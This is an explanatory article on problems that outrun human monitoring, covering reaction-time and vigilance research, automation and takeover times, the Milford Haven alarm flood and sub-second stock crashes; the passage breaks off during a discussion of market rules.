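# Problems too fast or too small for people to track, and the automatic systems that monitor and respond to them

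## When is a problem too fast or too small for a person?

People are responsible for many systems whose faults they cannot catch without help. Some faults are over before anyone can react. Others are too faint to see or too numerous to check one by one. Engineers use automatic monitors for these problems. A monitor is a device or program that measures the state of a system and acts when a reading crosses a limit. Whether a problem needs one depends on how long the problem takes to do harm and how long a person takes to respond. Psychologists have measured human response times since the nineteenth century.

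A car's airbag has to inflate faster than a person could trigger it. A frontal collision with a wall at town speed lasts roughly a tenth of a second, and the bag has to be full before the driver's head reaches it, about 50 to 60 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) after first contact. A sensor measures the deceleration, a controller determines within about 15 to 30 milliseconds whether the car has hit a wall or a pothole, and a gas generator fills the bag in the remaining time. Even a person who is waiting for a light to come on needs about 200 milliseconds to press a button in response, so a driver with a finger on an "inflate" button would press it after the crash was over.

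### The time-budget test

The sensor, controller and gas generator make up a monitoring and response loop: the repeated sequence of sensing a state, deciding whether it is a problem, and acting on it. A person at a control panel makes up the same kind of loop with eyes, judgement and hands. The loop's latency is the delay between an event and the moment the response to it takes effect, so for the airbag it includes filling the bag as well as deciding to fire. The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of a problem and the point after which nothing can prevent the harm. A loop is fast enough when

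detection time + decision time + action time < time budget.

An airbag system takes up to 30 milliseconds to detect a crash and decide whether to inflate the bag. Inflation takes about as long again, so the whole process just fits in the time available. A driver would need more than three times that long just to react.

Some problems, such as a crash, happen all at once, but many grow. The useful measure for a growing problem is its doubling time, which is how long it takes to double in size. (The growth rate is 0.69 divided by the doubling time.) If people can first detect a fire when it is an eighth of the size at which it gets out of control, they have three doubling times to respond, which is three minutes if the fire doubles every minute.

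A fast response is no use if the decision is wrong. A system can raise a false alarm when there is no problem, as when an airbag inflates because the car hit a pothole. It can also fail to raise an alarm when there is a problem, which is called a miss, as when the airbag doesn't inflate in a crash.

People can fail to respond to a problem in time for four reasons. It can be too fast, so that even an immediate and correct reaction comes late. It can be too small or faint, so that people detect it late or never, however much time they have to respond. It can be one of too many, each easy to deal with alone, so that it waits in a queue until the time to act runs out. Or it can be too gradual, with each step too small for anyone to notice. A slow leak may leave months in which to act and still do its damage because nobody notices it.

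### How quickly people react

The simplest test of reaction time uses one signal and one response. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 New Zealand adults aged 18 to 65 to press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The mean time was 231 milliseconds, which included delays from the equipment. Using a light sensor, the researchers found that the screen lit up 11.0 milliseconds after the computer sent the image. They also closed the mouse's switch with an electronic relay and measured a further delay of 6.8 milliseconds. After subtracting both delays, the mean human reaction time was 213 milliseconds.

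Earlier large computer-based studies had reported mean reaction times from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds. Equipment can add as much as 100 milliseconds, which Woods and colleagues suggest as one possible reason for the spread. Correcting for this delay gives the person's own reaction time, but control room designers need the uncorrected figure because operators also work through a screen and a button, which add to the total response time.

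The same people also did a finger-tapping test, which let the researchers separate the time taken to detect the target, about 131 milliseconds, from the time taken to move the finger, about 100. Even if a driver could trigger an airbag without moving, detection alone would take far too long. Reactions slowed by only 0.55 milliseconds per year of age, or about 20 milliseconds between the youngest and oldest groups. Reaction times have also changed little in over a century. Francis Galton recorded 181 to 189 milliseconds in the 1880s and 1890s, and the youngest group in New Zealand averaged 200 after correction.

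These are close to ideal conditions. The bull's-eye was nearly five centimetres across and of high contrast, a new one appeared every one to two seconds, and the whole test lasted about four minutes. Participants had nothing else to do. Even so, they missed about 3 per cent of the targets, meaning that they did not press between 110 and 1,000 milliseconds after the target appeared. Presses outside that window counted as false alarms and made up 3.2 per cent of responses. Woods and colleagues set the lower limit on the reasoning that nobody can see and respond in under 110 milliseconds. Participants who made more false alarms also missed more targets. A real warning usually comes unannounced to someone doing something else, and attention to rare signals declines over a long watch, so 213 milliseconds is best treated as a minimum.

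### Choosing takes longer than reacting

Most problems allow more than one response, and choosing between them takes time. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports a companion test of 1,466 people from the same pool of volunteers. They saw a letter and pressed one button if it was a blue P and the other if it was an orange P, a blue F or an orange F. The mean time was 550 milliseconds, or about 532 after the same equipment correction. Telling the letters apart and selecting a button added some 320 milliseconds to the simple reaction. Letters that shared the target's colour or shape took up to 50 milliseconds longer to reject than the letter that shared neither, which suggests that a fault resembling normal operation will also take longer to respond to. Response times increased by 2.8 milliseconds per year of age, more than in the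 simple reaction test, and participants pressed the wrong button on 6.5 per cent of trials.

The number of alternatives matters too. The original data go back to 1885, when a German researcher named Merkel had people rest their fingers on ten keys and lift the finger that matched a numeral, as *Information Theory and Cognition*, a review, recounts. The psychologist William Hick found in 1952 that response time rises with the logarithm of the number of choices. Hick's law, in his own form, is

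T = a log₂(N + 1),

where T is the mean reaction time, N is the number of equally likely alternatives and a is a constant fitted to the data. The added 1 stands for the possibility that no signal has come at all, which the person also has to rule out. Later researchers mostly use T = T₀ + a log₂ N. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes*, a modelling paper, finds this version more plausible because T₀ can absorb the fixed costs of sensing and moving.

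In experiments of this kind, people choose at a rate of about 5 bits per second, where a bit is the information needed to settle one choice between two equally likely options. The time per bit, a in Hick's formula, is therefore about 0.2 seconds. The formula then gives 0.2 seconds for one alternative, which is close to the measured simple reaction time, 0.4 seconds for three, 0.6 for seven and 0.7 for ten. Doubling a long list of options adds only about 0.2 seconds, which explains why people can cope with large panels at all. These times cover only picking a known response to a clear signal, not working out what has gone wrong.

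The law has exceptions. Practice shortens choice reaction times, and in well-trained people the number of alternatives can stop affecting them, according to research reviewed in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. Eye movements are another exception. *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection* (Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues, 2005) cites earlier experiments in which the eyes moved to a target just as quickly however many targets were possible. Practice can therefore make decisions somewhat faster in emergencies that people can list in advance, but it does little for a fault nobody has rehearsed.

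Hick took the law as evidence that the mind handles information at a constant rate, like a telegraph line. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes the psychologist Donald Laming's objection that the mathematics of communication lines depends on coding long runs of signals together, while a person in these experiments gets one signal at a time. Laming may well be right about the theory, but the time-budget test needs only the measured times, which his objection doesn't affect.

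### When a second problem follows the first

When two signals arrive almost together and each calls for its own response, people answer the second one late, an effect psychologists call the psychological refractory period. In the classic result, which *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck* describes, the delay appears when the signals are less than about 400 milliseconds apart, and each millisecond cut from that gap adds a millisecond to the second reaction time. If a choice normally takes 550 milliseconds and its signal arrives 100 milliseconds after another one, the response comes about 850 milliseconds after its own signal. In the paper's own experiment, when the second task was to judge a number, each millisecond cut from the gap added about 1.3 milliseconds, because the first response slowed down too.

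A common explanation, which *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts* calls the response-selection bottleneck model, divides each task into perceiving, selecting a response and carrying it out. In this model, perceiving and moving can overlap with another task, but people select responses one at a time, so the second choice must wait for the first. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* notes that other researchers think people choose to work on one task at a time as a strategy. If so, training might loosen the limit. Under either explanation, a driver who sees a pedestrian a tenth of a second after seeing brake lights reacts late to the pedestrian. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about four metres in the extra 300 milliseconds.

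The same limit applies to how many decisions a person can make per minute. In the letter test, the computer shortened the gap between letters by 3 per cent after every two correct answers and lengthened it by 3 per cent after every error. The shortest gap participants reached averaged 825 milliseconds, or about 73 letters a minute, and 93.5 per cent of responses over the whole test were correct. That was their peak pace, as the gap started at 2.5 seconds. The test had 140 letters, lasted about five minutes, and involved two buttons and no consequences. A monitoring job that requires two decisions a second is well beyond their peak pace.

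### What people can see

Detection comes first in the test, and the eye sets limits on it in time and in space.

A flashing light looks steady once the flashes come quickly enough. In ordinary indoor lighting this happens for most people at around 50 to 60 flashes a second, and a large, bright light can raise the threshold to 90 or so. Older fluorescent tubes on a 50-hertz supply flicker 100 times a second, and few people notice. People can still detect much faster flicker, up to several hundred cycles a second, when a sharp edge sweeps across the eye. A single flash also remains visible however short it is, provided it is bright enough; a camera flash lasts about a thousandth of a second. Above the threshold, people can no longer tell one flash from the next. If a relay chatters 200 times a second, its indicator lamp looks slightly dim but steady, so a person watching it sees no sign of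 a fault.

The smallest detail follows from geometry. A person with normal vision can tell two marks apart when they are about one arcminute apart as seen from the eye. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, or 0.00029 radians, and multiplying that angle by the viewing distance gives the size of the detail. At a reading distance of 40 centimetres:

400 mm × 0.00029 ≈ 0.12 mm,

about the thickness of a sheet of paper. At the 70 centimetres of the reaction-time tests the figure is 0.2 millimetres. On a chart 20 centimetres tall, viewed from 40, a reader cannot make out a change smaller than about one part in 1,700 of the full scale, although the instrument behind the chart may record it without difficulty. Magnifying the scale solves that problem only for someone who already knows where to look.

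People also see only a small part of a scene sharply. Zheng and Meister (2024) point out in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that resolution drops steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze. People believe they see the whole scene in detail because they find detail wherever they look. An operator may feel that an entire wall of displays is in view while reading only one small patch of it.

People with good eyesight can still miss gradual change. A sudden change catches the eye because it looks like movement, but a slow one lacks that cue. In laboratory demonstrations, viewers often miss a large object fading out of a photograph over about ten seconds, even while looking straight at it. To notice drift, a person has to compare the present with a memory of the past, and that memory is poor. As a test, Zheng and Meister suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the table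 they have just been looking at. If a bearing's temperature rises by a tenth of a degree an hour and someone reads it hourly from a gauge marked in whole degrees, each reading will look much like the one before, but after a week the bearing will be 17 degrees hotter. Comparing the current reading with last week's figure in a written log would reveal the problem immediately.

### How much people can take in

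Much monitoring consists of reading. Adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to earlier research cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). If each line of a computer's activity log holds 20 words, a person can read about 12 lines a minute. If the machine writes 100 lines a second, a person would need more than eight hours to read one minute of its output, even without stopping to think about any of it.

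Zheng and Meister tried to express the overall limit as one number. Their leading example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is 2 words a second. At 5 characters to the word, that makes 10 keystrokes a second. The tempting next step is to count the keys on the keyboard, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of new information. So

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

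They support the 1-bit figure by noting that expert typists slow down drastically when the text is random characters. Meister put the result another way in an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. In the next second, he said, the typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters, and picking one takes about 10 bits.

People take in information slowly even when they don't have to act on it at the same time. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, the player studies the cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. One record holder inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits a second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft reach about 10. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit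 about 1.6 billion bits a second, so people discard nearly all the information that reaches them.

The figure of 10 bits per second is rounded, and the evidence supports it only to within about an order of magnitude. The survey's entries range from about 5 bits per second for choice-reaction experiments to between 28 and 45 for reading and as much as 50 for recognising objects at a glance. Some of the entries come from champions. The average volunteer in a large typing study managed 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024), which is about 4 bits per second by the same calculation. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* estimates only 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, the high-level process that deals with what the senses pass on.

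The sharper dispute is over what the estimate leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that it ignores the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that counting them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski later made the case in a journal comment. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, the two argued that unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

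Zheng and Meister's reply on unconscious processing covers what the brain absorbs from the senses without noticing, but not the control of muscles. They calculate, for instance, that kittens raised among vertical stripes learned only about 2 bits from them. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, offers a way to reconcile the two positions, in which the 10 bits include choices that change the outcome of a task, such as which face of the cube to turn, but exclude the grip, the balance of forces and the small corrections that carry out the turn.

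Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks, where he called the argument "pretty airtight", but disputes it for the nervous system as a whole. The estimate applies to someone who has to read an alarm, work out what it means and choose a response, but not to the fast corrections that keep a cyclist upright.

Most of the figures below come from alert people who knew what was coming, so they flatter anyone on an ordinary shift.

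| Limit | Figure | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction time | 213 ms (231 ms before equipment correction) | 1,469 adults; one large target, one button | Woods and colleagues |
| Choice reaction time | 550 ms (about 532 ms after the same correction) | 1,466 adults; four letters, two buttons | Woods and colleagues |
| Cost of more alternatives | About 0.2 s per doubling | Worked out from 5 bits/s; shrinks or vanishes with practice | Zheng and Meister |
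| Delay to a second decision | About 1 ms for each ms of crowding | Signals less than about 400 ms apart | *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck* |
| Peak pace of simple decisions | About 73 a minute | Two buttons; from the average shortest gap reached in a 140-letter test | Woods and colleagues |
| Visible flicker | About 50 to 60 flashes a second | Indoor light; higher for large, bright lights | Textbook value |
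| Smallest visible detail | About 0.12 mm | 40 cm away, centre of gaze | Worked out from one arcminute |
| Reading speed | 238 words a minute | Adults reading English non-fiction | Xie and Alanwar |
| Deliberate behaviour overall | About 10 bits/s | Typing, games, memory contests; excludes unconscious control of movement | Zheng and Meister |

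## Why do trained people miss what they are set to watch?

In the reaction-time tests, a target appeared every few seconds, but someone who monitors a chemical plant may wait weeks for a serious fault. When a warning comes, they have to notice it, work out what it means and find out what the rest of the plant is doing before choosing a response. This takes longer than a simple reaction, and people often fail to notice the warning.

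### Watching for a signal that seldom comes

During the Second World War, British airmen hunting German submarines missed contacts that appeared on their radar screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating in 1943 and built a laboratory imitation of the radar operator's job (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). A pointer moved round a blank dial in regular steps about a second apart, and the observer had to report the occasional double step. The watch lasted two hours, and each half hour contained twelve double steps at irregular intervals among some 1,800 ordinary ones.

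Observers detected about 84 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and about 73 per cent in each of the next three half hours. This fall in the detection of rare signals as time on watch increases is called the vigilance decrement. Detection fell most steeply within the first 30 minutes.

Detection can decline within three minutes. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a newer task in which this happens. Pictures follow one another on a screen, most for 800 milliseconds and one in ten for 1,120, and the observer has to report the long ones. People also become slower to respond to what they do detect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of some 75 years of research, cites an early study in which response times rose over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes.

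### Failing to see, or hesitating to report

Researchers have argued since the early 1960s about what exactly declines. They frame the argument in terms of signal detection theory, which treats each look at a display as a measurement. Ordinary events produce readings scattered around one average, and real signals produce readings scattered around a higher one. The observer reports a signal when a reading exceeds some criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the two averages are:

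d′ = (average for signals − average for ordinary events) / standard deviation.

Detection can fall because sensitivity falls or because the observer becomes more reluctant to report and raises the criterion. Suppose d′ is 2 and the criterion lies halfway between the averages for ordinary events and signals. The observer then detects 84 per cent of signals and raises a false alarm on 16 per cent of ordinary events. If the criterion rises by half a standard deviation, detection falls to 69 per cent and false alarms fall to 7 per cent. If instead d′ falls to 1.5 and the criterion does not move, detection falls to the same 69 per cent, so only the false alarms, which stay at 16 per cent, distinguish this case from the first.

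Early experiments supported different explanations. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to growing reluctance to report signals, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of sensitivity in observers watching for brief pauses of a clock hand. In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile these findings, concluding that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard, such as the usual loudness of a tone. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 test conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of conditions, including many that did not fit Parasuraman's description.

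That result has a weakness, because observers in most vigilance tests raise very few false alarms. Suppose d′ is 4 and the criterion lies three standard deviations above the average for ordinary events. The observer again detects 84 per cent of signals but raises a false alarm on only about 1 in 740 ordinary events. If the criterion rises by half a standard deviation, detection drops to 69 per cent and the false alarm rate to about 1 in 4,300. In a test with 500 ordinary events, either rate will usually produce one false alarm or none. A researcher would see detection fall while false alarms stayed the same, and could wrongly conclude that sensitivity had dropped.

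Thomson and colleagues had participants watch a stream of words and respond to the names of four-legged creatures. For one group, they mixed in names of other creatures, which tempted people into false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers counted every word, but when they compared only the targets with the tempting words, they found a change in the criterion but not in sensitivity.

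Klein and Feltmate accept that a lack of false alarms can create an apparent loss of sensitivity, but they think denying the loss in every kind of watch goes too far. Parasuraman's own experiment supports them. His listeners rated their confidence after every sound, which gives a usable measure of sensitivity even when outright false alarms are few. He still found a loss when sounds came fast and listeners had to judge them from memory.

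Observers may also stop watching for a while because they look away, daydream or doze. These lapses reduce both detections and false alarms, so in the data they can look like a mixture of reluctance to report a signal and lost sensitivity. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, a recent analysis designed to separate the three causes found evidence for all of them, but later studies using the same method found only reluctance and lapses to be reliable causes. On present evidence, those two explain most of the decline. Because a person who isn't looking will miss even a brighter or larger signal, improving the signal will help less than designers might hope.

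People may grow more reluctant to report signals during a watch because they begin by expecting more than they get, then adjust as they learn the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies supports this idea. If it is right, people should do worse when signals are rarer, even on a short watch.

### Rare targets in plain view

Mackworth's double step was gone in a moment, whereas a baggage screener or radiologist can usually study an image until satisfied, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. But people searching images still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*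 lists later experiments that found the same effect with letters, driving hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have also found it in trained radiologists and American airport security officers, so professional experience doesn't remove it.

Real targets are often rarer than the ones in these experiments. Breast cancer screening in North America finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of targets in airport baggage checks well below 1 per cent too.

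When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them but also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they demand stronger evidence before reporting anything. They also search less. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people decided sooner that an image contained no target and looked directly at fewer of the objects in it.

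This behaviour is reasonable if every error counts the same. Among 1,000 images with ten targets, a screener who misses 30 per cent overlooks three. Cutting the miss rate to 7 per cent would save about two of them, so it would not increase total errors only if it added no more than two false alarms among the other 990 images. But missing a weapon or tumour does far more harm than taking a second look at a harmless bag or scan, so screeners whose habits minimise the number of errors will miss too many targets.

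### What automation leaves to the operator

The better an automatic system works, the less often its supervisor has to step in. Bainbridge (1983) described how this affects the people in charge of industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*.

She argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator to do the rest and to check that the automation works. The operator therefore has little to do when the system runs normally but must take over when something unusual happens.

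Experienced operators who have spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like beginners when they have to take over, because manual skill fades without use. A skilled operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Operators also lose their knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people acquire mainly by running the plant and seeing what happens. Takeovers usually follow a fault, so they demand more skill than ordinary manual control.

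The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over at once has no time to do this and acts on very little information.

The operator is left to watch, which Mackworth's work had shown people do badly after about half an hour. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers can require operators to write readings in a log, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. An automatic controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so the operator learns of the fault only once it is out of control.

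In her paper, Bainbridge supports her argument with observations and other people's experiments, mostly from the 1970s and early 1980s. Researchers can now measure how people resume control in cars that drive themselves part of the time.

### How long drivers need to take over

In conditionally automated driving, the driver may watch a video while the car drives, but must take over when it reaches a situation it can't handle. Takeover time is how long a person needs to resume control after an automatic system signals them to. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject. One of these covered 520 cases from published research, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and an overall average of 2.72 seconds, nearly 13 times the simple reaction time. Another covered 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers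 and gave a much lower average of 1.14 seconds, with individual manufacturers' averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

Some of the variation arises because researchers end their measurements at different moments. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel, and others until the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal through more than a tenth of its travel. The time to get hands on the wheel changes little between situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex, but the time to a deliberate input depends much more on what the driver has to understand first.

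Test conditions also differ. A demanding secondary task tends to lengthen takeover time, and an urgent situation shortens it. Older drivers were slower in some studies but not in others. Results from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Drivers in the manufacturers' cars may have had shorter times partly because they were watching the road more closely than volunteers who were busy with something else. Drivers also tend to take longer when the system gives them longer, so part of the range comes from how much time the experimenters chose to allow. Within a study, a few drivers typically take far longer than the average, so a time budget based on the average is too short for them.

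After deliberately turning the wheel, the driver still has to steady the car and complete the manoeuvre to have stable control. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that researchers recommended with the takeover times in the same studies, and found that the budgets were on average 6.00 seconds longer than the takeover time of 2.65 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers 74 metres before the first deliberate input and about 240 metres in the full 8.65 seconds.

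The individual recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Many experiments use 7, but one study found that drivers given 7 seconds had a poor understanding of the situation around them. If the request comes very early, though, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

These findings support Bainbridge's claim that a person who takes over quickly does so with little information. They test her claim about lost skill less well, since most participants presumably still drove their own cars. A driver can also see much of the problem through the windscreen, while a plant operator has to work it out from instruments.

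### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

A severe electrical storm hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994. This account follows *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Lightning started a fire, which led to the shutdown of the unit that supplied the refinery's cracking plant. During the morning, operators shut down all of the cracking plant except the catalytic cracker, which turns heavy oil into lighter products.

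In the cracker, a valve at the outlet of one vessel had closed, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel. Once the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, the pipework that takes waste gas to a burner. The flare system could not handle so much liquid. An outlet pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, reached a source of ignition about 110 metres away and exploded. The explosion came about five hours after the storm first upset the plant. The fires burned until the evening of 26 July.

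Investigators found that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. People in the letter test made simple choices at nearly three times that rate, but an operator has to work out how each alarm relates to others and whether it is a cause or a consequence.

The operators also lacked the most important information. The valve reading was wrong, and HSE found that the control panel graphics gave no adequate overview of the process. A display comparing the flow into and out of the vessel could have shown that liquid was going in and not coming out. Besides the alarms and displays, HSE blamed inadequate maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

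Current guidance sets much lower limits on alarms. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on the American standard ISA-18.2 and on guidance from EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users. It defines an alarm flood as more alarms than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. EEMUA's main guide, publication 191, recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady running and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset, according to the summary in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Emerson, a supplier of control systems, lists more than three alarms per operator in ten minutes as a level that calls for action.

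Human Factors 101 quotes an account of an Esso plant with a problem similar to Milford Haven's. Operators there normally faced at least 300 or 400 alarms a day, and investigators counted 8,500 in one 12-hour shift.

| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Steady running, recommended average | No more than 1 |
| Emerson's level for action, per operator | More than 3 |
| Alarm flood | More than 10 |
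| Esso plant, average over one 12-hour shift | About 118 |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 250 |

Even if the two operators at Milford Haven had split the alarms evenly, each would have faced 125 in ten minutes.

Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, tested whether the rate of alarms or the share of important ones matters more for detection. They presented an alarm every 1, 4 or 8 seconds and made 2, 6 or 10 per cent of them targets. The rate affected detection but the share did not. This seems to conflict with the work on rare targets, perhaps because all three shares were low, whereas Wolfe and colleagues compared 1 per cent with 50.

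### What breaks, displays and training can recover

Laboratory experiments strongly support giving people breaks. Mackworth found that half an hour off, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline in detection, while urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which pauses of 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of reactions. These results are a good reason to rotate people off a pure watching task within half an hour. Rotation is harder in a control room, where the replacement may need 15 minutes or more to learn what the plant is doing, so shifts would have to overlap or the pauses would have to be short.

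Telling people how well they were doing also helped in Mackworth's experiments. Real jobs seldom allow this, because a screener who misses a tumour may not find out for months, if ever. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that worked was giving searchers short bursts in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. This also increased false alarms. Rewards can help. People in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although rarity still influenced them more than reward did. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found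 that adding test images did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

The evidence for better displays comes more from accident investigations than from controlled trials. Stanton et al. recommend defining alarms carefully from the start and presenting them better, but they are wary of blocking alarms after the event because that can deprive operators of information. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators must have time to carry out their response before the plant's condition gets worse. Bainbridge warned that a display layout ideal for routine work may hide the early stages of a fault.

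Training can restore some of the practice that automation removes. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator sessions where that is impractical. Simple pictures of a control panel are enough to teach operators to recognise faults that show in a steady set of readings. Faults that show only through change need a simulator whose readings change over time, and training for fast, accurate reactions needs a highly realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so operators have to prepare for those by practising general methods of diagnosis. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, the ones that seldom need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

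## Which problems outrun people?

Training and better displays help only if people have time to use them. The operators at Milford Haven had about five hours between the first upset and the explosion. A driver taking over from an automatic system has a few seconds, and a power transistor that short-circuits can destroy itself in about ten microseconds (millionths of a second). All the time limits below are rough because they vary with the equipment and how early a monitor can detect the first sign of a problem.

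| Problem | Time budget | First sign | What defeats people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short circuit in a power transistor | About 10 microseconds | Surge of current | Too fast |
| Frontal car crash | 50 to 60 milliseconds | Sudden deceleration | Too fast |
| Loss of plasma confinement in a fusion device | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Slight changes in the plasma's temperature and magnetic field | Too fast, and faint at first |
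| Price crash or spike in one stock | Under 1.5 seconds | Wider gap between buying and selling prices | Too fast |
| Epileptic seizure | Seconds | Change of some microvolts in brain activity | Too faint and too fast |
| Fast computer worm | Minutes | Odd traffic from a few machines | Too fast, on too many machines |
| Refinery vessel filling with liquid | Hours | More liquid going in than coming out | Too many other alarms |
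| Defect on a silicon wafer | Hours to weeks, while the same fault spoils more wafers | A flaw tens of nanometres wide | Too small, with too many places to look |
| Overheating bearing | Days to weeks | A tenth of a degree an hour | Too gradual |
| Processor that miscalculates | Weeks | One wrong number and no error message | Too faint |
| Slow leak | Months | A small daily loss | Too gradual |

For the fastest problems in the table, even a second or two is only enough time for a person to press a button as rehearsed, not to work out what has gone wrong.

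### Share prices that crash in under a second

Trading programs can react to a price in less than a millisecond, so a share price can crash and recover before any trader notices. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, looked for such events in price records with millisecond timestamps for many stocks on several exchanges. The records ran from January 2006 to February 2011, according to a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots that trade* (2013). *Scientific Reports* published the study in 2013 under a different title.

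A drop counted as a crash if the price fell at least ten times without rising in between and lost more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. Spikes had to meet the same conditions in the other direction. The researchers found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day.

Shorter events were far more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000. The sizes of events longer than one second fitted a power law, in which each doubling in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. The fit broke down once the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and Johnson and colleagues concluded that below this point people no longer take part and a "machine ecology" of trading programs sets the price.

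They supported this with a model in which N traders each choose a strategy based on the last m price movements. The model has 2^(m+1) different strategies, and its behaviour depends on the ratio

η = 2^(m+1) / N.

When there are more strategies than traders (η > 1), few traders act alike, and price swings grow with the square root of the number of traders, N. When there are fewer strategies than traders (η < 1), many traders share a strategy and buy or sell together, so price swings grow in proportion to N. A program that must act within milliseconds has to be simple, so its m is small. With m = 3 there are only 16 strategies, so 1,600 programs would average 100 per strategy.

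The match with human reaction time is weak evidence because there is no single human threshold for the data to match. A trader can react in 213 milliseconds when waiting for one signal and in about 550 when choosing between two buttons. The model shows that crowding could produce such events, but not that it did. Johnson and colleagues note that ruling out other explanations may require data on who made each trade.

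In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blame the crashes on the rules of American markets. An exchange normally has to send an order to another exchange if the other shows a better price. A trader can avoid this with an intermarket sweep order, which executes at once on one exchange, provided the trader also sends orders to trade at the best prices on the others. The rule protects only the best price on each exchange, so a large sweep order can execute at worse and worse prices on one exchange while better offers, just behind the best price elsewhere, go unused.

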